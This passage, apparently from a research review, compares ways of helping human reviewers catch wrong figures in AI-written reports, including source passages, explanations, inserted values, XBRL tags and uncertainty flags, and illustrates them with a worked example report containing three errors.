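The speed of explanations doesn't make up for this. At these rates, the reviewer of the example report could check about 13 figures in ten minutes with PDFs, 18 with passages or 24 with explanations. If the reviewer chose figures at random, they would catch on average 0.5 wrong ones with PDFs, 0.7 with passages and 0.5 with explanations. With passages, they would also wrongly reject nearly three correct figures in the same ten minutes, against about one with PDFs. Passages are usually still the better choice, because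 someone can recheck a correct figure in a few minutes, but a wrong figure that the reviewer misses goes to the client. Passages could have a larger advantage in practice, because a 200-page filing takes longer to search than a news article.

The test conditions were unfavorable to explanations. The researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes objected to a wrong one. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was right or wrong. They also had no article to compare the explanation with. *Show me the evidence* reports that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people can also see the evidence. So the 40% applies to one-sided explanations that replace the evidence, and other kinds of AI verdict could do better.

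People who read the explanations also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating their trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the PDF group and 4.3 in the passage group. But they trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the PDF or the passages. Irons and colleagues suggest that the effect may reinforce itself, as people accept more answers, conclude that the AI is accurate and then check less.

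For short, single facts such as a location, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy. People were less accurate overall on lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article. On these, people with explanations did significantly worse than those with the PDF. People with passages also did worse than those with the PDF, but not significantly. Three paragraphs may leave out some of what a reader needs. People with passages also accepted fewer of these answers than people with the PDF did, perhaps because they rejected whatever they couldn't confirm. Irons and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs confirming, but it suggests that a reviewer who sees only three of the nine headcounts behind a correct total may reject that total.

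The participants were members of the public, and professional reviewers may care more about getting the answers right. The errors also differed from those in compiled reports. The wrong answers that the paper prints are mostly inventions, such as placing the Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, which a reader can spot at once from three paragraphs about Scotland. A misattributed figure is harder to spot because the passage does contain the number.

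### Links that help and links that mislead

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes an earlier form of the format, which linked single phrases to the source. The program showed a GPT-4 summary of a medical record next to the record. When readers hovered over a phrase such as "apart from an abnormal heart sound", the program highlighted the matching words in the record. GPT-4 also split the summary into claims and matched each claim to the record. Claims without a match stayed unmarked, which served as a warning to readers.

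Twenty people answered questions about records whose summaries contained errors. To answer correctly, they had to notice where the summary and the record disagreed. The links raised accuracy from 12.5% to 70% and cut the time per question from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. Confidence was about the same either way, so without links most people were wrong and didn't realise it. When experts had corrected the summaries, the links made less difference (90% correct against 75%, which could be chance).

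This is an impressive result for such a simple tool, but the records were only about 300 words long, and each question directed readers to a part of the summary that contained an error, a hint that a reviewer with 60 figures to check doesn't get. Clinicians judged 129 of the 159 links to be completely correct, 18 to differ slightly in meaning and 12 to be wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a reader overestimate how reliable a claim is. Experts can correct the links beforehand, but this took them 10 to 25 minutes for a typical summary of 150 words.

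*HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), a later study by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), found that highlights can make people worse at catching errors. Models marked the facts in a question and highlighted where each one reappeared in the answer. Sixty-three students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong, and each student saw either only highlighted answers or only plain ones.

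| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right about correct answers | 84% | 79% |
| Right about wrong answers | 55% | 72% |
| Average time | 47 s | 62 s |

Highlights saved students a quarter of the time, but the detection rate fell by about the same proportion, so a student would catch about 3.5 errors in ten minutes with or without them. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights still improve accuracy across a whole dataset because models are usually right. Any such improvement would come from accepting more correct answers, which doesn't help a reviewer find errors. Results varied widely among students, so the size of the drop in detection is uncertain.

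The two studies probably disagree because the links lead to different things. In *Traceable Text*, a link from a false claim often led to words in the record that contradicted it. The highlights in *HoT* led back to the question and only showed that the answer had used the facts in it. An answer can use the right facts and still be wrong because the reasoning is bad. Highlighting "412" in Castell's filing would have the same weakness.

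*eTracer* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests software that looks for evidence against a claim as well as for it. The program compares every sentence of an answer with every sentence of its sources and labels each source sentence as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Thirty people then looked for contradictions. They found 27.9% of them with whole documents, 23.4% with only the supporting sentences highlighted, and 51.9% with the contradicting sentences highlighted too.

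The small drop from 27.9% to 23.4% may be chance, but it doesn't suggest that supporting highlights help. Chu and colleagues suspect that readers mistake a set of supporting sentences for all the evidence. The improvement to 51.9% is much less likely to be chance, though people still missed nearly half of the contradictions. The result may not carry over fully to real reports, because natural contradictions were so rare in the material the team collected that annotators had to write 3,246 of the 3,340 in the dataset. A program of this kind could help with Castell if the filing's text states that revenue fell to $388 million, by showing that sentence next to the row containing 412.

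### What a passage must include

The Castell error shows how much depends on where the software cuts the passage. Here are four versions of what the reviewer could see next to "Castell Freight's revenue in 2025 was $412 million":

| Passage shown | What the reviewer can tell |
|---|---|
| "412", highlighted | The number is in the filing, so the figure looks confirmed |
| "Revenue 412" | The measure matches too, so the figure looks even safer |
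| "Revenue 388 412" | One of two numbers matches, but the years are missing |
| "Revenue", with 388 under "2025" and 412 under "2024" | The figure belongs to 2024, and the right one is $388 million |

The second version is the most dangerous because everything in it is true and agrees with the report. If the report had quoted no passage, a careful reviewer might have opened the filing and seen the years.

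To prevent this, a passage must show each part of the figure in the source's own words: the number, what it measures, for whom, when and in what unit. It also needs any condition that changes the meaning, such as "excluding acquisitions". These can be scattered across a filing, so software that takes the nearest 200 characters will miss several of them. It has to collect them separately and keep them attached to the cell. For a table, it should also show the neighbouring periods, so that the reviewer sees the right number as well as the wrong one. For Castell, a complete passage would be:

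| Castell Freight, income statement, $ million | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 388 | **412** |

A reviewer can check this within ten seconds, compared with the 33 seconds people needed with three paragraphs of prose in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

Readers don't always want this much context. Lin and colleagues asked eight people to rate passages from four documents, including a financial report and police records. On average, participants rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and passages chosen by embeddings 3.1. They judged that BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the embedding passages. Without a passage, they typically tried two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches. One participant complained that an embedding passage looked "more like a search result than provenance". The group was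 very small, and nobody measured whether the passages helped participants catch wrong answers.

For the financial report, people gave BLIP's passages full marks for usefulness but thought only 63% contained the right amount of information. One passage included Amazon's name along with the sentence "we employed 29,239 people", and readers considered the name unnecessary because they already knew whose report they were reading. A reviewer with 40 filings doesn't know which company a passage describes, and without the name could easily accept one company's headcount as another's. The company's name should therefore stay in the passage even if it looks redundant. Participants also asked for highlighting within long passages and a way to expand or shorten them. With that control, designers could show the cell and its headings first and leave the rest one click away.

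*DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test for research agents, has a record format that could serve as a template. Each value is listed with its entity, measure, unit and a short explanation of how it follows from the sources. Each source is retrieved and given a verdict on whether it supports the value. The record also notes whether several sources agree and, if not, why they differ. The format is meant for scoring agents, but a reviewer could use the same fields.

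No source passage supports Orland Packaging's invented retention rate of 94%. A keyword search that always returns three paragraphs will still return three, probably about Orland's customers, and they may make the figure look documented. If one mentions that 94% of deliveries arrived on time, a hurried reviewer could take it for confirmation. The software should instead leave the space empty and display a note that it found no passage with both the measure and the number. The empty space doesn't prove that the agent invented the rate, but it shows the reviewer where to look first.

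The total of 48,300 freight employees is the sum of ten headcounts, and it counts Brandt Lines twice. A reviewer could find the duplicate by comparing passages copied from the filings, but comparing ten passages takes far longer than ten seconds. If the software has saved each passage's location, it can compare the locations and warn the reviewer that two of the headcounts come from the same cell.

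## Figures inserted from the source instead of written by the model

A source passage helps the reviewer check a number that the model has typed, but the model can also avoid typing numbers. It writes a reference to a field in a dataset, and software replaces the reference with the value stored there. The model then can't mistype or invent the number while writing, although it can still refer to the wrong field.

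### How insertion works

Programmers have long used templates with gaps for data, but they had to write each template by hand. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, had a language model write the template instead, a method they call SymGen. The model receives the data as a list of named fields. Where a value should appear, it writes the field's name in double curly brackets. Software fills in the values and links each one to its field, so a reader who hovers over a number sees a description of it. If the filings behind the example report were already in a database, SymGen might produce these sentences:

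| What the model writes | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| `Castell Freight's revenue in 2025 was ${{ castell.revenue_2025 }} million` | Castell Freight's revenue in 2025 was $388 million |
| `Castell Freight's revenue in 2025 was ${{ castell.revenue_2024 }} million` | Castell Freight's revenue in 2025 was $412 million |
| `Orland Packaging kept {{ orland.retention_2025 }}% of its customers` | Orland Packaging kept undefined% of its customers |

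The first sentence is correct regardless of what number the model would have written. The second still contains the Castell error because the model chose the wrong year. The third exposes the fabricated retention rate because the database has no such field, but SymGen doesn't stop the model from typing "94" directly.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games and found that between 99.5% and 99.8% pointed to the right field. When software searched the data for each value after the model finished writing, only 35% to 46% of the links were right, since a matching value doesn't prove where a number came from. But each set of data covered a single game, so the model never had to choose between figures from different years, as it would in a company filing.

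The team then tested whether the links help people. Sixty people recruited online each checked four game summaries, two with links and two without, against the statistics. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error, which the researchers planted by swapping one reference for another whose value was at most two units away. Hovering over the wrong number would therefore reveal the mistake. In a practice example, a summary credited Stephen Curry with 38 points instead of 37, and the label on the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

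Participants took about 20% less time per summary with links, an average of 1.98 minutes instead of 2.50. They were slightly more confident with links but no more likely to catch the errors. That is disappointing, because the labels exposed exactly the kind of error the researchers had planted. The study had only about 120 judgements for each format, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Readers also had to hover over each of the many numbers in these summaries to see its label.

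A reviewer can see a label printed in the text without hovering. Software could insert the year from the same record as the revenue, so the second sentence in the table would become "Castell Freight's revenue in 2024 was $412 million". That sentence is true, and a reviewer who expects figures for 2025 has a good chance of noticing the year.

### Choosing what to insert

A model that can't alter a number can still pick an unsuitable one. In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write reports from finished statistical results, such as a comparison of brain connections in people with and without obesity. In one version, the model chose the findings and numbers, and software put them into a template. When the team repeated the task with the same statistical results, the numbers in the reports overlapped by 61.1%. In another version, called *claim-locked reporting*,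 software fixed each finding's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength of wording in advance, and the model wrote only the connecting text. The overlap rose to 98.5%.

A report can repeat the same mistake every time, so the team also had people read 120 clinical trial reports per method. Among the reports with a clear direction, 14.3% of those from the template reversed the trial's result, for example by turning a decrease into an increase, compared with 12.0% of those the model wrote freely. The template therefore did not reduce reversals. Claim-locked reports contained none, but the design almost guarantees this because software stored the correct direction before the model started writing.

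The brain study shows how a correct number can mislead. It found 10,041 connections that differed between the two groups, but only eight after adjusting for body mass index, the measure that defined the groups. A template could insert 10,041 correctly but omit that it was the count before adjustment.

For the example report, someone could first list the 60 figures it needs, such as the 2025 revenue of every freight company, and have software look them up. This suits a report with a fixed layout but is harder when the client wants the agent to work out what is important.

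### Claims tied to quotations

Insertion needs data in fields, but many sources are prose. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes CAMS, a system that summarises several news articles and ties every sentence to exact places in them. It has five steps:

1. A model splits each article into short claims and copies the words that support each one. Software finds those words in the article, and discards the claim if it can't find a close match.
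2. Software groups claims from different articles that mean the same thing and records contradictions, such as different death tolls for one event.
3. A scoring program selects claims that are important and well supported.
4. A model turns the selected claims into sentences and ends each sentence with the identifiers of its claims.
5. Another model checks each sentence against the quotations. The system tries to repair sentences that fail, and deletes them if it can't.

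Every sentence leads to a real place in a real article, even when the models make mistakes, because software found the place and stored it. Guan separates this guarantee from accuracy. The words at that place may not support the sentence, and the model still types the numbers. Guan lists five ways in which CAMS can fail, shown here with errors that could arise in the example report:

| Failure | Possible error | Rate in Guan's tests |
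|---|---|---|
| Extraction: the claim misreads its quotation | Revenue of $388 million becomes profit | 10% of claims, or 6% after filtering |
| Lost context: the model adds the wrong company, time or place | The 412 from the 2024 column becomes revenue "in 2025" | 12% |
| Wrong location: software finds the same words elsewhere in the document | The link for a headcount leads to a sentence about an earlier year | 4% |
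| Merged claims: the system treats two different claims as one | Average headcount and year-end headcount become one claim | 3% |
| Faulty verification: the checking model misjudges the support | It accepts a quotation about 2024 for a sentence about 2025 | No direct measure; a similar check for contradictions missed 35% |

Lost context is probably the biggest danger for figures. A claim has to make sense outside its paragraph, so the model must add whatever the quotation leaves out. For example, a table row containing 412 may not include the year, so the model can copy the row correctly and still add the wrong year.

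In Guan's human study, three graduate students judged 255 claims from each of three systems. They found that the cited text fully supported 89% of claims from CAMS, 82% from a system that cites short extracts and 68% from a model that cites whole passages. They took an average of nine seconds per claim for CAMS, 14 for the system citing short extracts and 31 for the model citing whole passages. At nine seconds each, the reviewer of the example report would have just enough time to check all 60 figures in ten minutes.

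But the students could see only the cited text, so the study doesn't test whether people notice when an extract leaves out something important. CAMS cited only about 22 tokens (words or parts of words) per claim. Guan acknowledges that this brevity may explain some of the time saved, and an extract that short could easily omit a column heading. CAMS also costs about eight times as much to run as a single request to a model.

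An answer can be wrong even when the text it quotes contains its number. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, asked ten small open models 1,000 questions each about 90 US company filings. Every answer had to name a page and quote text from it that contained the number. Software rejected answers that broke these rules, but 944 wrong answers still passed. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, and 30% used the right line but the wrong period or column. For example, one model quoted a line of four numbers from Bank of America's accounts and gave the third instead of the fourth.

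When an answer failed the check, the model could try again. Retries never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and for four models they significantly increased it, because a model could look for another line that contained its wrong figure. Larger models may make fewer such errors.

### Inline XBRL and the wrong year

The XBRL tags in US filings record each number's company, measure, period and unit, details that a quotation can leave out. Since 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has phased in *inline XBRL*, which attaches the tags to the numbers on the page. According to the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026), this lets a company prepare a single document that both people and software can read.

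When a reader clicks a tagged number in the SEC's viewer, a window shows its period, scale and other details, along with a definition of the concept it is tagged with.

For Castell's revenue, software could put the sentence and the tag side by side:

| Field | Sentence in the report | Tag on the number |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Castell Freight | Castell Freight |
| Measure | Revenue | Revenue |
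| Period | **2025** | **1 January to 31 December 2024** |
| Unit | US dollars | US dollars |
| Value | 412 million | 412 million |

The reviewer can see the error without opening the filing, and software can refuse to insert a value from the wrong period. This requires the agent to record what it is looking for, in this case Castell's revenue for 2025, before it fetches the number.

Tags may also prevent scale errors like those in Nandula's test. The SEC's report to Congress cites a 2025 study by Farr and others in which such errors virtually disappeared when language models received financial data in XBRL.

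But companies sometimes get the tags wrong. The SEC's *Incorrect Context Dates for Reported Facts* (2022) lists dates carried over from an earlier filing, wrong years on comparative figures, and calendar year-ends for companies with a different financial year. If Castell had tagged its $412 million as revenue for 2025, every field in the table above would match, but the column heading on the page would still be "2024". The reviewer should therefore see the heading as well as the tag.

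Scale errors also occur. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) describes a company that reported the value of its publicly held shares as $800 million on the page but tagged it as $8 billion. The problem has persisted. A later SEC notice, republished by XBRL US (2025), describes a company that tagged $78 million as $78.

Such examples don't show how common tagging errors are. For *FinAuditing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,545 official error messages about 372 companies from 2020 to 2024. Improper negative values made up 8.1% of the messages and one type of failed calculation check 5.7%. These are shares of the messages, not of all tagged numbers, so they don't give an error rate. The messages also come from automatic rules, which may miss a wrong but plausible date.

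### Totals that show their inputs

For a total such as the freight companies' headcount, software has no single value to insert. The model can instead write a formula, and software can calculate the result and show the inputs. In one of SymGen's basketball summaries, the model wrote a half-time score as the sum of the fields for the first two quarters. A visible formula also exposes strange steps, as in another output where the model added one to a value for no good reason.

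For the freight companies, the agent would write a sum of ten references. If the software sorted the inputs by size, the reviewer would see:

9,400 + 6,100 + **5,200 + 5,200** + 4,700 + 3,900 + 3,800 + 3,600 + 3,300 + 3,100 = 48,300

Each number would link to its place in a filing. The sum has ten inputs for nine companies, and 5,200 appears twice. Both links lead to the same cell in Brandt Lines' filing, so this is a duplicate and not two companies with the same headcount. Without it, the total is 43,100. The reviewer doesn't need to redo the addition, because the software added correctly and the error is in the inputs.

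An automatic check for repeated cells would miss the duplicate if the agent had taken Brandt's headcount from two different pages under two names. Matching by meaning helps only partly, since CAMS failed to group about 21% of the claims that belonged together. A registration number would identify each company more reliably than its name. The display should also list the nine companies the total should cover, because a missing company is harder to notice than a repeated one.

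XBRL is also a partial precedent for this. Tagged filings can record which items add up to which totals, and the viewer described in Arelle's *User Guide* lets readers follow those calculations. But these calculations connect items within one company's accounts, so they can't be used to show how a total across nine companies was reached.

### Figures that exist only in prose

Headcounts and customer retention rates usually appear in the narrative part of a filing, outside the tagged financial statements. Before software can insert them, a model or a person has to turn them into data, and this step is unreliable. In Nandula's test, the models correctly answered 79% of questions about the current period in the main financial statements, but only 41% of questions about numbers in running text. In *FinTagging* (2025), a test of how well models tag financial reports, mistakes in extracting the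 numbers carried over into later steps. Even when the correct accounting concept was among the candidates, the models often failed to pick it.

Inserting a wrong figure from a database can make it look more trustworthy. If the agent had stored an invented retention rate of 94% for Orland Packaging, the software would insert it and link it to a database record. Each value taken from prose therefore needs a quotation and its location in the original filing, and the reviewer's link should lead to that passage instead of the database.

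The agent could also bypass the database and type "94%" itself. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a way to make this visible. The model attaches a record's identifier to each number it writes, and the display software checks the number against that record. The software marks matching numbers as verified, puts a warning on those that don't match and leaves numbers without an identifier unmarked. The model can't fake the mark, because only the display software can add it. For example, the World Bank's figure for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 is 5.7%. If a model typed 6.0% without an identifier, the number would appear unmarked.

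Orland's 94% would have no mark either, and would stand out if most other figures had one. But Solatorio warns that models may fail to attach identifiers, which would leave many correct numbers unmarked too. Readers may also take a mark as proof that the whole sentence is right, though the software compares only the number with the record. Castell's $412 million would get a mark if the model attached the record for 2024, even if the sentence was about 2025.

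## Uncertainty flags and AI-written verdicts

Solatorio's mark records a simple comparison between a number and a stored value, but most other marks on AI output depend on a model's judgement. An *uncertainty flag* shows how unsure the system is about a word, a claim or a whole answer. It appeals to a reviewer with 60 figures to check in ten minutes, because it seems to reduce the job to checking a handful of doubtful ones.

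### Three marks that look alike

Suppose an amber dot appears beside "Castell Freight's revenue in 2025 was $412 million". It could have any of these meanings:

| Meaning of the dot | What produces it | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| The model was only 70% confident | The model that wrote the report | The figure may be worth checking |
| Castell's filing contradicts the figure | A second model that compared the sentence with the filing | The filing probably gives another number |
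| Nothing has compared the figure with the filing | A record of which checks the software ran | The check still has to happen |

A confidence score describes the model, a verdict describes how well a sentence matches a source, and a "not checked" label shows that no check was run. Software can produce this label without AI by listing the checks it ran on each figure and labelling those that had none. Designers can easily leave the label out. For example, the deterministic checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues skips whole numbers, so it would return nothing for 412 or 48,300. If the display showed these in the same plain text as figures that had passed, the reviewer couldn't tell them apart.

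People confuse the possible meanings of AI confidence ratings. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight US chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about designs that showed the AI's confidence in an answer. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and saw no need to check again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

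### How software produces a confidence score

**Token probabilities.** A language model gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one. Software can turn these probabilities into a score for each word:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's tokens)

If a word has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their average log probability is −0.34 and the word's uncertainty is 1 − e^(−0.34), or 0.29.

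The uncertainty score measures how predictable a word was, not whether it is true. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) gives the example of a sentence calling Marie Curie a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901 (it was 1903). "Physicist" is correct but gets a moderate uncertainty score, because other words could easily have followed "Polish". The Castell figure is wrong, but the score would not reveal this, because the agent made the mistake while reading and the score only measures uncertainty during writing. If the agent's notes already give $412 million as the revenue for 2025, "412" is by far the most likely token and its uncertainty will be close to zero.

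**Stated confidence.** The system can ask the model how sure it is, on a scale from 0 to 100. This takes little compute and works with any model, but the stated confidence is often too high. A variant asks the model whether its own claim is true and uses the probability of the answer "True" as the score. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, it favoured "True" for 93.8% of claims, so the scores were of little use.

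**Agreement across samples.** If a model answers the same question several times and keeps changing a detail, that detail is probably a guess. Zhang and colleagues generated 20 extra responses to each question. A judge model split the original response into claims and decided whether each extra response supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. Then

uncertainty = contradicting responses / (supporting + contradicting responses)

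With 12 responses in support, four against and four silent, the uncertainty is 4/16, or 0.25. Generating 20 responses for every answer takes a lot of compute, so a small trained add-on called SPANUQ predicts this score from the model's internal activity as it writes. Only developers with access to that activity can use it.

The team also had five people judge 2,000 claims by Qwen3-14B, of which 18.6% were wrong. The paper reports that after removing the fifth of claims with the highest SPANUQ uncertainty, 10.5% of the remaining claims were wrong. We can calculate from this that the removed fifth contained (18.6 − 0.8 × 10.5) / 18.6, or 55%, of the errors.

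| Method of choosing the fifth to flag | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Asking the model whether the claim is true | 28% |
| Stated confidence | 29% |
| Agreement across ten samples, with one score per response | 31% |
| Spread of the token probabilities | 35% |
| SPANUQ | 55% |

The common methods are only a little better than chance. The model was also answering general questions, largely from memory, so the percentages may differ for an agent that works from documents.

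### Errors that repeat

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the model makes the same mistake in every response, the responses agree and the uncertainty is low. Human judges found that 5.8% of the claims with the lowest uncertainty were wrong. The method also raises false alarms, since 22.3% of the claims with high uncertainty were correct.

This way of measuring uncertainty would miss two of the errors in the example report. Suppose the agent writes its report 20 more times from the same notes. The notes give Castell's revenue as $412 million, so all 20 reports do too, and the measured uncertainty is zero. The notes also list Brandt Lines twice, so all 20 reports give the total for the freight companies as 48,300. To expose these errors, the agent would have to reread the filings for each report, which could make the job about 20 times as expensive. Even that would fail if the software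 that converts the filings to text always scrambles the same table.

The invented retention rate for Orland Packaging is easier to catch, because one report may give 94% and another 91%. But the formula ignores responses that don't mention a claim. If 18 of the 20 reports omit Orland's retention rate and two repeat the 94%, the uncertainty is 0/2, or zero, even though the 18 omissions are the best sign that the figure has no source. Ignoring omissions makes sense for general questions, where a response can skip a true detail for many reasons. For a report with a fixed list of figures, designers should count omissions separately.

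### What people do with confidence marks

The largest experiment on where to put confidence marks found no benefit for accuracy. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, analysed responses from 192 US graduates who didn't work in medicine. Each saw eight answers by GPT-4o-mini, four of them wrong, to difficult medical questions and gave their own final answer to each question. They could open the links in the AI's answers or search the web.

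Four groups of 48 people saw the same answers. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a bar showing the model's stated confidence in the whole answer. A third also saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step. The last saw the answers with individual words shaded red, based on token probabilities.

| | No marks | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
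| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Rejected a wrong answer (detection rate) | 48% | 45% | 48% | 43% |
| Rejected a correct answer (false rejection) | 17% | 23% | 18% | 11% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Word-level marks raised agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, a statistically significant increase, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. The detection and false rejection rates follow from how often people agreed with wrong and correct answers. In signal detection terms, shading words left sensitivity about the same (1.0 compared with 0.9 without marks) but raised the criterion from 0.5 to 0.7. The shading seems to have made people more willing to accept answers in general, much as AI explanations did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassured people, which makes sense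 because most words in a shaded answer have little or no shading. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

When the marks were on the reasoning steps, people agreed with the AI about as often as without marks, but link clicks fell from 55.7% to 31.8% of trials and web searches from 34.2% to 24.7%. The participants may have studied the diagram instead of checking the sources. The exact size of the drop in clicks is doubtful. The paper's text and table give different click rates for the group with reasoning steps, and in the detailed results the range for one click rate extends to 103%, which is impossible for a share of trials, so the figure may be a count of clicks instead. But both measures of checking fell, and people in this group also reported relying more on the AI.

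The experiment tested unreliable marks, not whether accurate ones would improve detection. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select for accurate scores because they wanted to reproduce what current systems might show, and they acknowledge that such scores are often overconfident. They also balanced the questions for correctness and level of uncertainty, so wrong answers may have been no more likely than correct ones to have high uncertainty. If so, the marks couldn't have helped anyone tell them apart. The questions were also harder to check than a revenue figure in a filing. They were hard to settle even with a search engine, and one participant who described checking carefully got only half of them right.

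Confidence marks can also change the impressions of people who have nothing to check. In the main experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 US adults each saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, sources combined with cautious or confident wording, or none of these.

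Among people who saw some indication of confidence, high confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. Both effects are small, and many ratings were no different from those of people who saw no indicator. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator made no clear difference to their trust, but they lost more trust in the chatbot if a wrong answer had come with high confidence. The participants couldn't open any sources, so the experiment doesn't measure checking. Their position was closer to that of a reviewer who approves a report without opening the filings.

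### Flags that lead to a check

Flags look more useful when they come with a ranking and a suggested next step. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 students to prepare background material for a teammate from AI-written biographies and explanations of historical events or scientific topics. The students could check only five statements per text, for example by opening a Wikipedia page.

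Each student used two versions of the tool. The simple version labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, marked smaller parts of sentences, ranked them by how likely they were to be unsupported, and marked possible inconsistencies between statements. Each item had a card that explained what might be wrong, what evidence would settle it and what the student could do, such as search the web, ask another model or postpone the decision. Both versions used the same main confidence score, which the team had trained on 7,059 pieces of text that an AI judge with web search had labelled as supported or unsupported. This gave the score a firmer basis than a model's self-assessment.

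| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on correct statements, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Time to carry out and record each check | 3.5 min | 2.7 min |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The difference in correct judgements could be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. Nearly every statement the students checked with U-Lens was wrong. Assuming they judged right and wrong statements equally well, they identified about 3.5 errors per text with U-Lens and 2.0 with the sentence labels. They chose the tool's main suggestion in only 43 of 90 checks, so they weren't following it blindly.

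The study can't show which feature helped most, because U-Lens changed several at once. It also didn't include a version without flags. The texts were unusually favourable for flags, since the team had excluded any that were nearly free of errors. The example report has only three wrong figures, so a reviewer making five checks would check at least two correct figures even with a perfect ranking. The cards told students what evidence to look for but didn't show any. A card for Castell could include the table row with both years.

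### Verdicts on whether a source supports a claim

A second system can compare the report with its sources instead of estimating the first model's confidence. This is an *entailment check*, which tests whether a passage, if true, would make the claim true. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, built a tool that does this for summaries of many documents. A language model splits each sentence into claims. Software then retrieves source sentences with similar meaning or enough words in common, and another model call gives each claim one of three badges:

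- *Supports* means that the retrieved passages together establish the claim.
- *Contradicts* means that they show an important part of it to be false.
- *Insufficient evidence* means that they do neither.

In the paper's example, a summary states that Hurricane Harvey intensified over unusually warm water and reached Texas as a Category 5 storm. The tool marks the claim about warm water as supported and the category as contradicted, because a source gives Category 4. The reader can click the badge for each verdict to see the reasons and passages behind it.

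For Castell's revenue, the model should return "contradicts" if the software retrieved the row and the column headings, but could easily return "supports" if it retrieved only "Revenue 388 412". Orland's retention rate should get an "insufficient evidence" badge. The freight companies' total of 48,300 might get one too, but so could the correct total of 43,100, since neither number is in any filing. That badge also appears when the search misses existing evidence, so a reviewer needs to see which passages the model read before treating it as a warning about the figure.

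Eighteen people tested the tool on three collections of 60 news articles. The study compared ways of arranging the documents, and every version had the same badges, so it can't show whether badges help or whether people notice a wrong one. Arranging the documents by their relevance to the summary raised the average score on ten tasks from 6.3 to 8.6 and cut the time from 12.3 minutes to 8.2. Most of the improvement came from tasks such as identifying topics, and the arrangement made little difference to the three tasks about support and contradiction.

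Verdicts also depend on which model gives them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge, from another company, re-grade 30 of the research papers in their benchmark. With the same instructions and criteria, it passed twice as many as the official judge. Both judges ranked the groups of agents, one group per company, in the same order. Verdicts in a report may likewise be more reliable for deciding which figures to read first than which are correct.

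Many tools add a written explanation to the verdict, and the evidence on these explanations is mixed. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines *false trust* as the share of the answers a person judged correct that were wrong. In its experiment, with 25 people per condition, participants judged more AI answers correct when they saw the model's reasoning or a justification written afterwards. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Of the four kinds of support it compared, AI explanations helped people correct the most AI errors, though only 47.5% of them.

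The tasks may explain the difference. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can spot a gap in the explanation. But if a table's column headings are missing, a reader can't work out by reasoning which year $412 million belongs to. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants found explanations useful as hints about where the AI was less reliable, but the evidence mattered most to them.

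### Reading only the flagged figures

Flags also affect how people treat unflagged text. Several students who used U-Lens told Mei and colleagues that they had paid less attention to it, and one said there was "no way" they would check an unflagged sentence. Others did extra work because they worried about what the tool had missed. Zhang and colleagues also warn against relying too much on unflagged text.

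Suppose the example report has flags on seven of its 60 figures, namely Orland's retention rate and six correct figures. The flags catch one error in three and raise six false alarms:

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 51 | 53 |

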